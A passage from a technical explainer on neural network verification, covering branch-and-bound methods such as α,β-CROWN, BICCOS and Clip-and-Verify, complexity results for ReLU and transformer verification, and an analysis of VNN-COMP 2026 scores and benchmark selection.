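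The first split closed one of its two cases immediately, so the number of open cases stayed at one. Often, though, a split improves the bound in both halves but closes neither, so one open case becomes two. If every case needs 20 splits before it closes, the search ends with about a million closed cases, and if every case needs 21, it ends with about two million. A slightly tighter bound can therefore halve the work by closing cases one split earlier. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Clip-and-Verify* that making k unstable neurons stable divides the worst-case number of cases by 2^k.

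### Split constraints as multipliers

Ordinary bound propagation can use a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0 only to make the first ReLU linear. Its last step sets each input to its lower or upper limit without checking whether the resulting point satisfies the constraint.

Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on y in the last case of the table, where both ReLUs are on and y = 2·x1. Over the whole square, 2·x1 can be as low as −2, but only on the left edge, which isn't part of this case. The minimum within the case is 0.

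β-CROWN, published in 2021, brings the split constraints in through multipliers. Since z1 and z2 are never negative in this case, subtracting any non-negative multiple of them can only lower the right-hand side:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2, for any β1, β2 ≥ 0.

The bound is still −2 with both multipliers at 0, but with both at 1 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so the bound is exact. In a deeper network, the backward pass adds the multiplier's term when it reaches the split neuron's layer. The verifier adjusts the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps, hence the name α,β-CROWN. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and a GPU can still process thousands of cases at once.

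The multipliers could also tighten the limits l and u of hidden neurons after each split, but in practice this takes too long because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. As Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain, existing implementations therefore kept the limits computed before the first split, which left their relaxations looser than necessary.

### Cuts and learned conflicts

A cut is an extra inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes some points the relaxation allows. For the two-ReLU network, the joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 is a cut, and it lowered the bound from 3 to 2 without any split. GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use general linear cuts, again through multipliers. These cuts can come from a mixed-integer solver.

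BICCOS gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose it has closed the case in which z1 is on, z2 is off and z3 is on. No counterexample can then have that combination of states, which BICCOS can express with the 0/1 variables from the mixed-integer encoding:

δ1 + (1 − δ2) + δ3 ≤ 2.

This inequality can tighten the bound elsewhere in the search, including where the verifier has fixed only one or two of these ReLUs.

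In tests by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network, the highest possible certified accuracy was 53 percent. β-CROWN reached 42 percent, GCP-CROWN with solver cuts reached 47.5 percent, and BICCOS reached 48 percent. β-CROWN took an average of 4 seconds per proved image, while the other two took between 9 and 10.5 seconds.

NeuralSAT, which Duong and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores such a conflict as a logical clause, much as Planet does. If the search later turns z1 on and z2 off, the clause forces z3 off, and the verifier needn't compute a bound for the case where z3 is on. In the two-ReLU example, closing the case z1 < 0 shows that the first ReLU must be on in any counterexample. Closing the case z2 < 0 shows the same for the second ReLU, so only the pattern with both ReLUs on remains.

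### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three strips. If the verifier recomputes l and u in each strip, linear bound propagation gives upper bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. This proves y ≤ 2.5 without fixing the state of any ReLU.

One such cut can narrow the ranges of all the neurons at once, so this approach works well for networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance and control. It is impractical for images, because halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 picture just once would produce 2^3,072 boxes. A verifier has to split neurons for image classifiers, which is why Li and colleagues tested their method on them.

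Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, helps with both kinds of split by using information that verifiers used to throw away. In the example, the first bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, already proves the property wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only the strip from 0.5 to 1 is left to check. In that strip, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, so the triangles are smaller and the new bound is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8. This is at most 2.4, which proves the property without a split.

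The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs, as in this example. Complete clipping uses the constraints to tighten the limits of individual neurons directly. For a single constraint, the verifier can find the best limit by sorting candidate values for one multiplier. On a GPU, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a leading linear programming solver capped at ten iterations.

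Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested both versions on three benchmarks that call for input splits:

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
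| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Fewer cases didn't always mean less running time. On the lsnc benchmark, complete clipping removed 96 percent of the cases but cut the running time by only 27 percent, because each remaining case took longer. On the nn4sys benchmark, it made the verifier slower.

Clipping helped most on a much harder problem, proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion cases, and with complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. Clipping helped less on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS proved 121 properties alone and 131 with clipping, out of at most 168.

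### Choosing the next split

Choosing a poor ReLU to split near the start of the search adds a lot of work, because every later case inherits that split. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR only to shortlist splits, then computes the bounds that result from each one.

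Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead, but only near the start of the search. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, they count how many ReLUs become stable in each half of a trial split. If the counts are a and b, the split scores a·b/(a + b + 1). Stabilising nine ReLUs in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while stabilising five in each scores 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because an easy half doesn't help much if the other half stays hard.

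With this rule, Marabou solved 47 of 235 queries on one benchmark, up from 30 with BaBSR alone. On digit classifiers the rule made little difference, and in two of the eight comparisons it led to slightly fewer solved queries. In α,β-CROWN, it cut the average time for proofs that needed a search by 15 to 24 percent, depending on the network, and led to two more solved queries. The trial splits slow down easy queries. One that had taken Marabou 0.22 seconds took 2.48, while a hard one dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

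Li and colleagues choose each split based on where the last bound failed. After the first split in the two-ReLU example, the bound for the case z1 ≥ 0 reaches 3 at the point (1, 1). The network actually outputs 2 there, so the point is not a real counterexample. The whole error of 1 comes from the second ReLU, whose input there is 0 but whose triangle allows an output of 1. The verifier should therefore split on z2.

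In a larger network, their method multiplies each ReLU's error at the false alarm by its weight in the bound. It counts only errors from the upper line, since the verifier can already reduce errors from the lower line by adjusting α. On one CIFAR-10 network, counting both kinds of error raised the average number of splits from 578 to 43,855.

The new rule's results against BaBSR were more mixed. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the average number of splits from 1,699 to 8, although the median query needed only one split with BaBSR. On a wide network, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884 but lowered the median from 5 to 4. It did better on most of the wide network's queries and much worse on a few. FSB needed fewer splits on average than either rule on all four networks tested.

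With all these rules, the verifier still computes a bound after every split. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these computations in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. They found that bounds almost always improve with each further split, so the main unknown is how many splits it takes to close a case. Their tool, BMiner, estimates this number from how quickly the bound has improved so far. It fixes that many ReLUs at once, checks the bound, and corrects the estimate. For each ReLU it has fixed, it then queues the case with the opposite state, so the search still covers every case.

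On 500 queries about five image classifiers, the better version of BMiner took 17 to 29 percent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. It proved 373 properties to α,β-CROWN's 364. It could be up to 16.7 percent slower when its estimates overshot.

### Closing in from both sides

The methods so far focus mostly on the safe bound. E-Globe also looks for the worst output the network really produces. It writes each unstable ReLU as z = p − q and a = p, where p and q are non-negative and p·q = 0. At most one of p and q can then be positive, so the description is exact without any 0/1 variables. The constraint p·q = 0 makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may return an input that is only locally the worst. But any solution it finds is a real run of the network, so it either refutes the property or shows how close the network comes to violating it.

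Li, Kazi and colleagues compared this solver with a standard gradient-based attack on 100 CIFAR-10 queries with ε = 0.03. On average, the solver came within 0.003 of the true worst-case score, while the attack was off by 0.2. E-Globe combines the solver with β-CROWN's safe bounds and stops once the gap between the two is small enough. Depending on how large a gap the user accepted, it was up to two or three orders of magnitude faster than mixed-integer programming. The team showed this speedup on only one hard query. They class E-Globe as incomplete because it can stop while the threshold still lies inside the gap.

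### What decides whether a search ends

A search that splits only on ReLUs must end, at least in theory, because it can fix each ReLU only once, and when all of them are fixed, a linear program decides the case. Duan and colleagues prove more generally that a search that adds boundaries as it runs will end with a proof or a counterexample if it eventually examines every unresolved region and can add only finitely many boundaries.

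Input splitting doesn't meet the second condition, because a verifier can keep halving boxes forever. Suppose the property for the two-ReLU network were y ≤ 2, which is true but leaves no margin. A square box of side h at the corner (1, 1) contains points where z2 is positive and points where it is negative. The upper bound on y over this box is 2 + h/2, which stays above 2 however small the box gets. Splitting on the ReLUs proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before. If there is any margin between the true maximum and the threshold, input splitting eventually succeeds, since the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink.

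With either kind of split, the margin affects whether the verifier can finish within a realistic time limit. Proving y ≤ 3 requires no splits, but proving y ≤ 2.5 requires two ReLU splits. In a large network, the verifier can have to remove nearly all the relaxation error to prove a property with a narrow margin, and each further split may double the number of cases.

Running times are therefore very uneven. On one of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, BaBSR needed a median of 52 splits per query but an average of 63,474, and it timed out on 5 percent of the queries. Better bounds and branching rules let a verifier finish more of the hard queries, but are unlikely to eliminate hard queries altogether, because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

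## What theory says about the limits

Calling verification NP-complete means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a fast algorithm for verification would yield fast algorithms for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Fast" and "quickly" here mean that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the query. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

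### Encoding a logic problem in a network

Katz and colleagues published a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete alongside Reluplex in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and fixed gaps in both halves of the proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness.

One half of the proof shows that every violated property has a short certificate that is quick to check. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but did not show that one with a manageable number of digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program decides whether any counterexample produces it, and if one does, standard results on linear programs guarantee one of reasonable length. The same argument shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below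 a fixed limit.

The other half shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

The ReLU outputs 1 only if all three literals in the clause are false, which makes the expression 0. Otherwise the expression is 1, so summing it over all clauses gives the number of clauses satisfied.

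But inputs are real numbers, so the encoding must also exclude values such as 1/2. The function x − ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so requiring it to equal 0 restricts x to 0 or 1. The 2017 proof used a different function, which allowed every value between 0 and 1. With every variable at 1/2, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, so even a contradictory formula would have appeared satisfiable. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version.

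Sälzer and Lange also fitted the whole encoding into one hidden layer with a single output. For n variables between 0 and 1 and m clauses, the output is

y = Σ |xi − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three parts),

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every clause is satisfied. The property y < n/2 therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. The problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and constants come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

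Finding a counterexample is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) classifies the complementary task of proving that none exists as coNP-hard. Unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no short proof in any format.

Computing approximate bounds is also hard in the worst case. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes a logical formula as a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. A polynomial-time method whose upper bound was always within 10 percent of the true maximum could distinguish them, so no polynomial-time incomplete verifier can guarantee that accuracy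 on every network unless P = NP.

### Few inputs help only in shallow networks

The limit of about 20 billion regions for 300 ReLUs on five inputs applies only to a single layer. In a deeper network, each layer can cut every existing region again. The collision-avoidance networks have six layers of 50 ReLUs. One such layer can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38. This is a worst-case limit, and Hanin and Rolnick's result for random weights suggests that typical counts are far lower.

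*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists a network's linear regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n ReLUs each, it takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial factor. With one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies n^(hd) by 32 for five inputs and by about 10^15 for 50 inputs.

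Froese and colleagues proved that if 3-SAT takes exponential time, as most theorists assume, then for a fixed number of layers the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d. This would rule out any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on d, such as 2^d.

The proof encodes the problem of whether one can pick a node of each colour from a graph with k colours so that every two picked nodes are joined by an edge. The network has one hidden layer and k inputs, each of which selects a node of one colour. The nodes are numbered so that the sum of any two numbers identifies the pair, which lets the network detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. If such a set of nodes exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, one point for each node and each edge. Otherwise the maximum is at least one point lower.

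With unlimited depth, even a network with a single input can be hard to verify, because one number can encode many variables as its digits. Froese and colleagues built networks whose early layers extract the digits one at a time and whose last layers evaluate a formula on them.

The difficulty also depends on the question. For a network with one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide whether two different inputs ever give the same output in time that grows as (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of n. Questions about changes to the weights are harder. If a network has no ReLUs, a linear program can answer any ordinary question about its inputs. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that a question about faults in such a network's weights is ∃ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

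### What relaxations cannot prove

NP-completeness does not determine how tight a fast bound can be on a particular network. Other theorems concern the relaxations themselves, and several apply to every network that computes a given function, so choosing different weights would not help.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly. But once there are nine points, interval arithmetic cannot prove, for any such network, that every input within 1/2 of each point gets that point's label. For deeper networks, three points are enough to produce some valid robustness property that intervals cannot prove. However, an earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function on a bounded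 region, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as one likes, though that network may be large.

The triangle relaxation does better with one input but fails with two. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no ReLU network computing max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The obvious network is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Evaluating the function at the top corner of the box would give the true maximum, because the function never decreases in either input.

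The "convex relaxation barrier" of Salman and colleagues limits methods that relax each activation function separately. They proved that solving the relaxed problem directly gives the same best bound as applying Lagrange multipliers to the original problem, so many verifiers that seem different have the same limit. The barrier depends on treating a ReLU as a function of one number, z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but uses the individual inputs that make up z.

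The two-ReLU network from earlier shows the gain. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, while the triangle relaxation gave a bound of 3.

Joint constraints on several neurons have limits too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the best possible relaxation of this kind, which takes the convex hull of an entire layer at once. Their example uses the same square of inputs, from −1 to 1:

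- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5);
- the output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The network can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the (u1, u2) plane, but whenever both values are positive their sum is at most 1, so the smallest possible output is 1. The convex hull also includes the midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0, and constraints from later layers cannot remove that point. The relaxation therefore can't prove even that the output is above 0. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and the result extends to relaxations that span any fixed number of layers.

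Mao and colleagues also proved that adding a polynomial number of ReLUs to a network, without changing the function it computes, can make the layer-by-layer bounds exact. No such rewriting exists for single-neuron relaxations. The rewriting doesn't avoid NP-completeness, because computing the convex hull of a wide layer is itself intractable. Complete verifiers also overcome these barriers, by splitting the problem into cases.

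### Transformers and token inputs

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain feed-forward layers, so the hardness carries over to them. The 3-SAT encoding is simpler when inputs are made of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, because nothing has to be added to exclude values between true and false. Suppose a prompt has n tokens, each either "true" or "false". If the token vectors have a separate entry for each position, attention can average them into a record of which positions hold "true", and one ReLU layer can count the satisfied clauses. Given enough numerical precision to distinguish m satisfied clauses from m − 1, where m is the total number of clauses, deciding whether some prompt of length n satisfies all m is NP-hard with a single attention layer.

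If prompt length is limited, the set of prompts is finite, so a verifier could in principle try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^90 prompts of 18 tokens, roughly half the number of on-off patterns for 300 ReLUs. Without a length limit, trying prompts could find a violation but could never prove that there are none.

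Bound propagation avoids this obstacle because it works from the weights. Agarwal and colleagues propose a different approach, which is to approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton (a finite-state machine with numbers on its transitions) and analyse the automaton instead. But their procedure fills a table with the model's output for every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table would have about 10^20 entries.

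### From the worst case to real networks

These hardness theorems show that hard-to-verify networks exist, but not that training produces them. The difficulty might depend on exact relationships among the networks' weights, in which case adding a little random noise to the weights would make the networks easy to verify.

Soltanalian found that adding small random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make verification easy. He studied networks that encode 3-SAT problems, with weights and constants between −1 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to each value. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial average time on the noisy versions of every such network. The noise rarely changes the correct answer because the gap between the network's maximum output and the threshold grows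 with the number of clauses, faster than the noise can close it. At the sizes he considers, the probability of a change is below 0.04 percent.

The gap in these networks is about 5 percent of the maximum, so a query can be hard even when it isn't borderline. But Soltanalian still starts from a network designed to be hard, and he states that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms when there are few inputs or few unstable neurons, or when training creates favourable margins.

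Salman and colleagues' experiments show how much the training method matters. They compared two digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, both with two layers of 100 ReLUs. They trained one on adversarial examples and the other to be easy to certify. The table gives bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after a change of up to ε.

| Training | Lower bound from an attack | Range from mixed-integer programming | Upper bound from triangles |
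|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% |
| For certification | 13.4% | 14.5%, settled exactly | 17.2% |

For the first network, the exact solver hit its one-hour limit on many queries, and the triangle bound was at least 27 percentage points too high. For the second, the solver finished every query, and the triangle bound was off by less than 3 percentage points. The worst-case theorems apply equally to both architectures, so they cannot explain the difference.

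Success on benchmarks is also weak evidence that hard cases are rare, because people choose the queries. Under the 2026 competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the time limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per query in a set of 100. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. Both rules favour problems that existing tools have some chance of solving, although one benchmark, SAT-ReLU, does use networks built from logic formulas. A high score therefore gives little indication of how a tool will perform on a new network designed without verification in mind.

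## What the competitions measure

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, is the broadest comparison of verifiers on shared queries and machines of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner solved 94 percent of the queries in the main track, but many of those queries concern small networks, few inputs or properties that turned out to be false. Ladner and colleagues list each tool's results on each benchmark, which are more useful than the overall figure.

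### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types that cost the same. In 2026, ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

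A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Finishing faster earns no extra points. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a verdict of "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

They then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The 12 instances of cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, therefore count as much as the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers.

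The regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Benchmarks that won fewer votes from the teams went into an extended track of 245 instances.

### The 2026 results

The best possible score in the regular track was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, the baseline that uses no search.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
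|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

A property counts as "solved" whether a tool proves it or refutes it. α,β-CROWN proved 59 percent of the properties and refuted 35 percent. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, it earned the full 100 points by refuting 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

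Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every one. Without safeNLP, the share of instances solved by α,β-CROWN, the winner, drops from 94 to 91 percent. It also solved every instance of 12 other benchmarks, so more than half of the regular track can no longer measure improvement in the best tool. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 206 concern networks that classify images or detect objects in them.

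Scores from different years are hard to compare. They are relative to the best entrant, so a tool's score can fall without the tool getting worse. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest with 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN won both years. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although its developers list the same version of their code for both years. PyRAT stayed third but moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

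The collision-avoidance benchmark allows comparison over a longer period because it still uses the 45 networks and ten properties from the 2017 Reluplex work. Verification originally took from seconds to days per query, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware presumably accounts for some of the gain, but GPUs are not essential, since nnenum solved 183 queries without one.

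### A verifier written with a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from plain-language instructions. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

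Vibecheck scored 97 percent as many points as α,β-CROWN, which several groups developed over years of research. The organisers recorded no wrong verdicts from Vibecheck. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same university. It solved 1,378 instances and finished eleventh, though it ran without a GPU and took part in only about half of the benchmarks.

Most of the methods in Vibecheck had already been published, and many of the benchmarks had been public for years. This probably made the project well suited to a coding agent, which could implement a known method and immediately test it on known queries. The result is strong evidence that a small team with an agent can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but weaker evidence that agents can extend what verifiers can prove. Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one benchmark, TinyImageNet, by 178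 to 177.

### Network size and number of inputs

The next table orders eight benchmarks by the size of their largest network. The inputs column gives the number of values that the property allows to vary, and the last column gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
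| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
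| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The largest networks have the highest solve rates, and the lowest are for the vision transformers, which have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16. This partly reflects how people chose the instances, but the larger networks also have features that make them easier to verify than their size suggests.

A lattice network computes its output along many parallel paths. Most tools accept only ordinary layered networks, so the benchmark stacks the paths into fully connected layers, which leaves many of the 67 million weights at zero. Because the network has only two inputs, a verifier can also cut the square of allowed inputs into small pieces. Even SobolBox, which bases its "proved" verdicts on sampling, got all 32 instances right. The generators in cGAN turn five numbers into a picture of a vehicle, and each property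 restricts those numbers to small ranges.

VGGNet16 is a full-sized image classifier. Its 18 properties concern particular photographs, and α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took 17 to 19 minutes each, close to the average limit of 20 minutes, and presumably let many pixels vary. Vibecheck proved 16 properties, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15. Together, the proofs cover variations of at most 18 photographs.

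The TinyImageNet network is a residual network, meaning that some connections skip layers, and has 17 convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties and refuted 38, solving 177 instances in total. Bright came third with 140, and PyRAT solved 110. The gap between the tools is wider here than on VGGNet16.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Each property allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by one brightness level. α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties and Vibecheck proved 111, and neither found a counterexample.

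Act, which came tenth overall, reported far more, returning "proved" on all 200 vision-transformer instances. Its running times stay near one second, even on an instance that took α,β-CROWN 55 seconds, and it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with counterexamples, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Until someone confirms Act's proofs by another method, 123 is the safer figure for the state of the art.

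LSNC-ReLU shows that small networks can also be hard to verify. Its single network has 275 parameters, but the properties cover whole regions of a simulated quadrotor's states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that hold.

Parameter counts do matter for memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard implementations of bound propagation must keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, would need 28 gigabytes for its weights alone, which is more than the competition's GPU can hold. The largest network in the regular track would need about half a gigabyte.

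### How much needs a search

SuperSimple solved 46 percent of the regular track with an attack followed by two rounds of bound propagation, which gives a rough idea of how many instances need no splitting into cases.

SuperSimple did much better at refuting properties than at proving them. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27 percent as many. The safeNLP benchmark again affects the figures, because SuperSimple found all 662 of its counterexamples. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple found two thirds as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and a quarter as many proofs.

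The share varies greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple's proofs | α,β-CROWN's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Distribution shift (distorted handwritten digits) | 53 | 64 |
| SAT-ReLU (logic formulas) | 31 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

The malware benchmark is nearly useless for comparing search methods, since SuperSimple, which does no search, solved 149 of its 150 instances. SuperSimple was built partly to find such benchmarks. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet arose because the proposers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify.

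For that reason, 27 percent probably understates how often bound propagation alone would succeed on unfiltered queries. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU. It solved none of the 100 instances in MetaRoom, a benchmark about small camera movements, although eight other tools each solved at least 90. Its failure there seems more likely to be due to slow hardware or a software fault than to the instances requiring search.

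### How the queries are chosen

Some proposers select instances that are hard but potentially solvable. The α,β-CROWN team supplied seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. For CIFAR-100, it removed the pictures on which CROWN could prove robustness and kept a small share, about 18 percent, with known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, it removed the pictures that were easy to verify and those on which an attack succeeded, then drew 100 of the rest for each network. A solve rate of 61.5 percent on that benchmark therefore does not measure the share of CIFAR-10 pictures on which the networks are provably robust.

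Other proposers adjust the verification problem. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, the proposers chose the size of the input changes and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack succeeded. ReluSplitter rewrites networks from older benchmarks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Another benchmark deliberately includes properties of image classifiers that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Harder instances show differences between the tools more clearly but lower the solve rates.

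Time limits, which proposers set, also affect the results. A safeNLP query gets 20 seconds. The CORA team allowed an average of 30 seconds in its own benchmark to encourage fast verification. Each benchmark is capped at six hours, so a proposer who adds instances has to shorten the time for each. Two benchmarks went over the cap in 2026, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours, but the competition still has no room for a proof like the quadrotor one, which took α,β-CROWN 22 hours with complete clipping. A timeout means that a tool did not finish within seconds or minutes, but an engineer certifying an aircraft component might be willing to wait for days.

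Teams can also tune their tools, because they provide their own settings. NNV's developers, for example, describe adapting their approach to each benchmark. In 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers for programs that generate instances from a random seed, which makes it harder to tune a tool to individual pictures. Teams can still study the networks and the kind of property beforehand. NeuralSAT's developers report using no tuning, and the tool solved 78 percent of the instances, though it lost points for wrong verdicts. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future contests include reducing tuning and designing benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

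The field is small enough that the same people often fill several roles. Bak, one of the competition's two general chairs, proposed or co-proposed three of the regular benchmarks and entered two tools. The other chair, Taylor Johnson, belongs to the teams behind NNV and n2v. The organisers publish the result files, the scoring scripts and the evaluation software, so outsiders can check the scores.

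## Training networks so that they can be verified

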